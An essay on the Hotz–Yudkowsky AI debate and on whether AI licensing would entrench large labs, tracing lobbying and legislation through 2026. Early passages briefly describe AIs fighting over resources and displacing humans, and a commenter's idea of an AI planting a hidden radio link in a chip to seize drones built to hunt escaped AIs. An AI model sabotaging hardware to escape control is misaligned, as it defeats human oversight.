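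A larger gap in his answer is that AIs that fail to cooperate with each other aren't necessarily friendly to humans, as *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* points out. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who published timestamped notes on the debate, was baffled by Hotz's closing position. Hotz said AIs would fight each other over resources forever, and that this would be fine for him. He had argued earlier that they would go after easier targets first, such as Jupiter, and that if they came back for people it would be a later generation's problem. Mowshowitz thought such a war would escalate much faster than Hotz realised, and that even a slow one would lead to a future without humans.

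Mowshowitz also criticized Yudkowsky. He found it hard to believe that superintelligences would all unite against humanity, and he thought Yudkowsky's argument did not need that claim. That seems right, since people caught between warring machines could lose everything even if the machines never made a deal.

Hotz's plan works better if people keep control of some capable AIs. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion argued that people could do this by giving each AI a narrow task and hiding its purpose. For example, an AI could design a chip without being told that it will go into a drone that hunts escaped AIs. Another commenter said that if they were the AI, they would build a hidden radio link into the chip and take over the drones.

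### How long there is to decide

Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, took Hotz's main argument to be that people will have time to adjust. Hotz told Yudkowsky that timing mattered because it determines when to shut AI down. Yudkowsky replied that nobody would know exactly when the dangerous systems were about to arrive.

Hotz estimated that humanity had about 80,000 times the compute of all its machines. The machines would need about 16 doublings to catch up, which would take about 64 years at his rate of one doubling every four years, but about 16 years if their compute doubled every year. His estimate also compares all machines with all people, whereas Yudkowsky was worried about a single system far ahead of everyone.

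In the debate, Hotz predicted that superintelligence would not arrive within ten years, or by 2033. In late 2026, experts still disagreed about whether he was right.

Miessler sided with Yudkowsky on limiting compute. His one reason for hope was that early disasters would probably be visible. If someone used an AI agent to hire a swarm of drones and murder an activist in public, he expected lawmakers everywhere to act within days. This is an argument for waiting before imposing limits, but it is weaker for open-weight models because developers can't recall them after release.

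## Who licensing would have caught, and what the labs lobbied for from 2023 to 2026

Whether a licence would have shut out developers like Hotz depends first on the threshold. The best-known figure from 2023 is 10^26 FLOP of training compute, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) suggested it that July as a first way to pick out models that might need regulating, since it was perhaps more than anyone had yet used. President Biden used the same number in an executive order that October. The order required companies training models above the threshold to report their training runs and safety tests to the government, but did not require them to get permission. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

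### How long Hotz's machines would take

A tinybox, at its announced speed of 738 teraflops, would need about 4,300 years to perform 10^26 operations. comma.ai's training cluster, at 40 petaflops, would need about 80 years. Even the 3,000 graphics cards that Hotz planned to buy for Oregon in 2026 would need more than eight years, if each is as fast as one of the six cards in the original tinybox.

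The table also includes two lower thresholds. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify the general-purpose models whose developers have the heaviest duties, and Biden's order used 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

| Hardware at full speed | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tinybox | 4,300 years | 430 years | 4.3 years |
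| comma.ai's cluster | 80 years | 8 years | 29 days |
| 3,000 cards in Oregon | 8.6 years | 10 months | 3 days |

Real training runs often get less than half of a machine's top speed, so the true times would be longer. Even at top speed, reaching 10^26 operations in 100 days would take about 15,700 tinyboxes, which would cost $235 million. Carnegie Endowment (2025) puts the cost of a leading AI system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and counts only five to ten American firms that make such systems.

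A licence required at 10^26 operations would therefore have applied almost only to companies that were already large. But a company the size of comma.ai could cross the biological threshold in a month.

### Small developers and borrowed models

The best reply to this arithmetic is that a rule binding only big companies can still hurt small developers, like Hotz's customers, because they mostly rely on those companies' open-weight models.

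A common rule of thumb is that training compute equals six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Meta trained its largest LLaMA model of early 2023, with 65 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of the 10^26 threshold. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, which is more than a third of the threshold. Neither model would have needed a licence at that threshold, but compute had grown about 70-fold in 17 months, and another threefold increase would have taken Meta above it.

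Lowering the threshold would hurt Hotz's customers in the same indirect way. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tinybox owner would still have to train a model for 430 years before needing a licence, but Meta would have needed one for Llama 3.1.

The capability threshold Altman preferred gives small developers less certainty, because better algorithms could eventually let a small team cross it on modest hardware.

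### The case for a licence, and two replies

Anderljung and colleagues included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though according to a note in their paper, neither the authors nor their employers necessarily endorse every claim. They described a deployment licence, which a company would need before releasing a model widely, as a drug maker needs approval before selling a drug. They also described a development licence, which a company would need earlier, because thieves could steal the model or the company could use it internally before release. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, and that imposing it on the models of 2023 could be excessive.

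They also took capture seriously, and attributed it mainly to regulators knowing less than the firms they oversee. They proposed drawing on independent experts, involving a wide range of interest groups in rule-making, and requiring former officials to wait before working for the industry. They accepted that regulation can strengthen established firms and suggested subsidies to help smaller organisations comply. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, where one of the lead authors worked, published a post about the paper that acknowledged the industry's "clear conflict of interest". Its writer still expected some form of licensing to be needed.

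These remedies mostly address the agency's independence. Subsidies would help a small company pay for its own licence, but they wouldn't help one whose supplier had been refused permission to publish a model.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made that his main objection. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose model, any more than they can guarantee the safety of a computer or a pen, so a developer can only keep the full model private and sell restricted access. People inside the company would then have far more power than its customers, and could extend their lead by using the full model to build better ones. An open model could never meet the same safety standard, because anyone can retrain it. Howard wanted governments to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than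 its development.

He warned that licensing would invite regulatory capture. If AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, he wrote, some capture of a valuable market would be a shame, "but we can live with it." He worried more about a few organisations controlling something extremely powerful, which is close to Hotz's own argument.

Two of Howard's supporting claims are weak. He thought compute limits were unenforceable because volunteers could train a model together over the internet, and he cited Hotz's tiny corp as a sign that ordinary people would keep the means to train. Hotz himself doubted that pooling computers this way would work. Howard also wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful, since models do harm only when somebody uses them. But in September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations sent Senate leaders a letter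 that refers to loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. Testing a model is a way of using it, so development and use are hard to separate for the most capable systems.

Tom Wheeler objected to AI licensing based on his experience as chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he wrote that broadcasters' licences originally came with duties to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices, and that the industry got those duties weakened or removed. In this case of regulatory capture, the licences made their holders rich, and the holders used the resulting political power to protect themselves.

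However, the commission has to turn some radio applicants away because two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, while an AI agency could license every developer that passed its tests. Wheeler also expected "pirate AI", meaning that people would ignore the licensing system and use free open models. If those models are good enough to defeat the system, an AI licence can't be worth as much to its holder as a broadcasting licence. He called Altman's plan two-thirds of the right idea. He wanted to keep the agency and the standards, apply them to all AI providers, and drop the licence.

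### Lobbying in Brussels, and an interview study

In Europe OpenAI lobbied against strict rules, which the labs should have asked for if they wanted to keep rivals out. TIME reported in June 2023, a month after Altman's Senate testimony, that the company had urged European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk under the AI Act. Keeping them out of that category would have spared OpenAI some of the law's heaviest duties.

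Wei, Ezell and colleagues looked for this kind of influence more systematically in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews, each 40 to 60 minutes long, with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer asked what the companies wanted, showed the expert a table of ways to influence policy, and asked which of those ways mattered most at the time.

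Agenda-setting, or steering what policymakers talk about, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academia in 10, and control of information in nine. Influence through the media came up in seven, as did influence through the status of executives and engineers.

Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two doubted it was happening. One said that a regulatory barrier "just simply doesn't apply" when a training run costs a billion dollars. The other said AI companies were not yet seeking such barriers because they had not managed to commercialise their products. That second reason no longer holds, because the companies now have very large businesses to protect.

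The study reports the beliefs of a small group of experts, some of them chosen for convenience. Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy had been captured. Still, the study describes a kind of capture that the slogan about licensing leaves out, in which a company gets a rule weakened for its own benefit. For example, one expert said companies had tried to raise the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced.

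Wei and colleagues also questioned whether some companies that accuse others of capture are sincere. Their examples include statements by Delangue and by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

### California's two bills

The first large test in the United States was California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill for models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, but not to get a licence. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some, and wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

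Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. That limit protected small developers, but Newsom argued that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

OpenAI's opposition is hard to reconcile with a plan to use regulation to keep out competitors, but it also casts doubt on how much the company wanted regulation. Altman had asked for strict rules when no bill was pending, but OpenAI fought a milder bill that was close to becoming law.

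In May 2025 Sam Altman rejected the central element of his 2023 proposal, telling senators that requiring government approval before a company released a model would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. In August OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed parallel European or federal agreements. The same month, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light AI regulation. Brockman gave his own money, so the fund shows what one of OpenAI's leaders supported but is not direct evidence of the company's policy.

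California passed a second bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it exempts smaller developers from those duties even if their models are powerful. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

### Sacks against Anthropic

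In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that SB 53 exempted smaller companies, that Anthropic had supported the exemption, and that start-ups were among its most important customers.

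The exemption is a good answer to the claim about start-ups, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had nothing to gain from the law. CX Today's *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy* points out that companies that already invest in safety may find compliance easier when their competitors face the same rules. Anthropic said that without a law, labs might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had described the same incentive more critically, as a wish to turn existing practices into law and force competitors to match them.

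But the competitors in that case are OpenAI, Google and Meta, so if Anthropic was trying to raise its rivals' costs, it was targeting other very large companies.

Some general evidence also counts against Sacks's reading. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator, partly because of the risk of capture, yet it says that in recent decades technology firms have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for barriers against competitors. It adds that doctors, lawyers, teachers and other groups whose work AI threatens might try to capture such a regulator too.

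### OpenAI's requests in 2026

In June 2026, Altman was still urging lawmakers to reject proposals for federal sign-off before release, and to give the Commerce Department more money and scientists for testing, according to *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump had just signed an order asking companies to voluntarily submit models for up to 30 days of testing before release.

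Meanwhile OpenAI had become more supportive of state laws. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, promoted what he called "reverse federalism", in which states agree on similar rules that Congress can later adopt nationally. OpenAI now supports SB 53 and comparable laws in New York and Illinois. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also requires outside audits. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, often a critic of the company, said he was pleasantly surprised that OpenAI had endorsed the laws.

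In September OpenAI went further and called for mandatory national rules based on capabilities (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The proposed rules included independent assessment, incident reports, and alignment tests that a model must pass before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Six days later, CBS News reported that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, its first endorsement of a federal requirement for third-party audits (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

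A mandatory test before deployment is close to a licence if a government agency decides whether the model has passed, because the company then needs the government's permission, whatever the law calls it. The test is much weaker if the company decides, or an auditor it chose and paid. ARI and its co-signers pressed this point in their September letter, which asked Congress to let the government, rather than the AI companies, set the safety standards.

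Altman and Brockman returned to the subject on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, dismissed this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

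OpenAI seems to resist rules that would delay its products and accept rules that it can already meet or that might replace something stricter. That would explain its changes of position more simply than a wish to keep out new competitors or a fear of catastrophe. Neither motive fits well with its opposition in 2024 and 2025 to rules that applied almost entirely to large firms.

### The slowdown lawsuit

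By September 2026 the labs were also accused of colluding without a regulator's involvement. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* that Altman said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, and that pacing was not the same as stopping. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

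An agreement among the leading labs to improve their products more slowly would be a cartel, not regulatory capture. Customers might lose, but the agreement could help small developers rather than hurt them, because they would have time to catch up unless a law held them back as well.

### The bills before Congress

Three serious bills on advanced AI were before Congress in December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

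Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the bill that matches what Altman asked for in 2023, because it would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current practice, which suggests that the testing, voluntary in June, had become less so by December.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding and sets no binding federal safety standards. OpenAI backed parts of an earlier version. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve, which is closer to Leahy's cap on compute than to a licence. Most of the draft's measures would not take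 effect for 18 months.

MONITOR and SAFE were days old at that point. How the labs lobbied on them is a better test of their motives than any hearing. A lab that wants licensing to keep out competitors would be expected to support MONITOR and ask for a low threshold with few exemptions for small firms. Lobbying for a high threshold or for voluntary testing would be evidence against that motive.

For small developers, much depends on how a licensing law would treat open-weight models. The best of these now come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading closed models. An American agency could stop Meta, but not a company in China, from publishing a model. Small American developers might therefore still have models to build on, but they would depend on foreign suppliers, and Congress could restrict the use of those models too. These foreign models also weaken the safety case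 for refusing an American release, unless the American model is well ahead of what anyone can already download.
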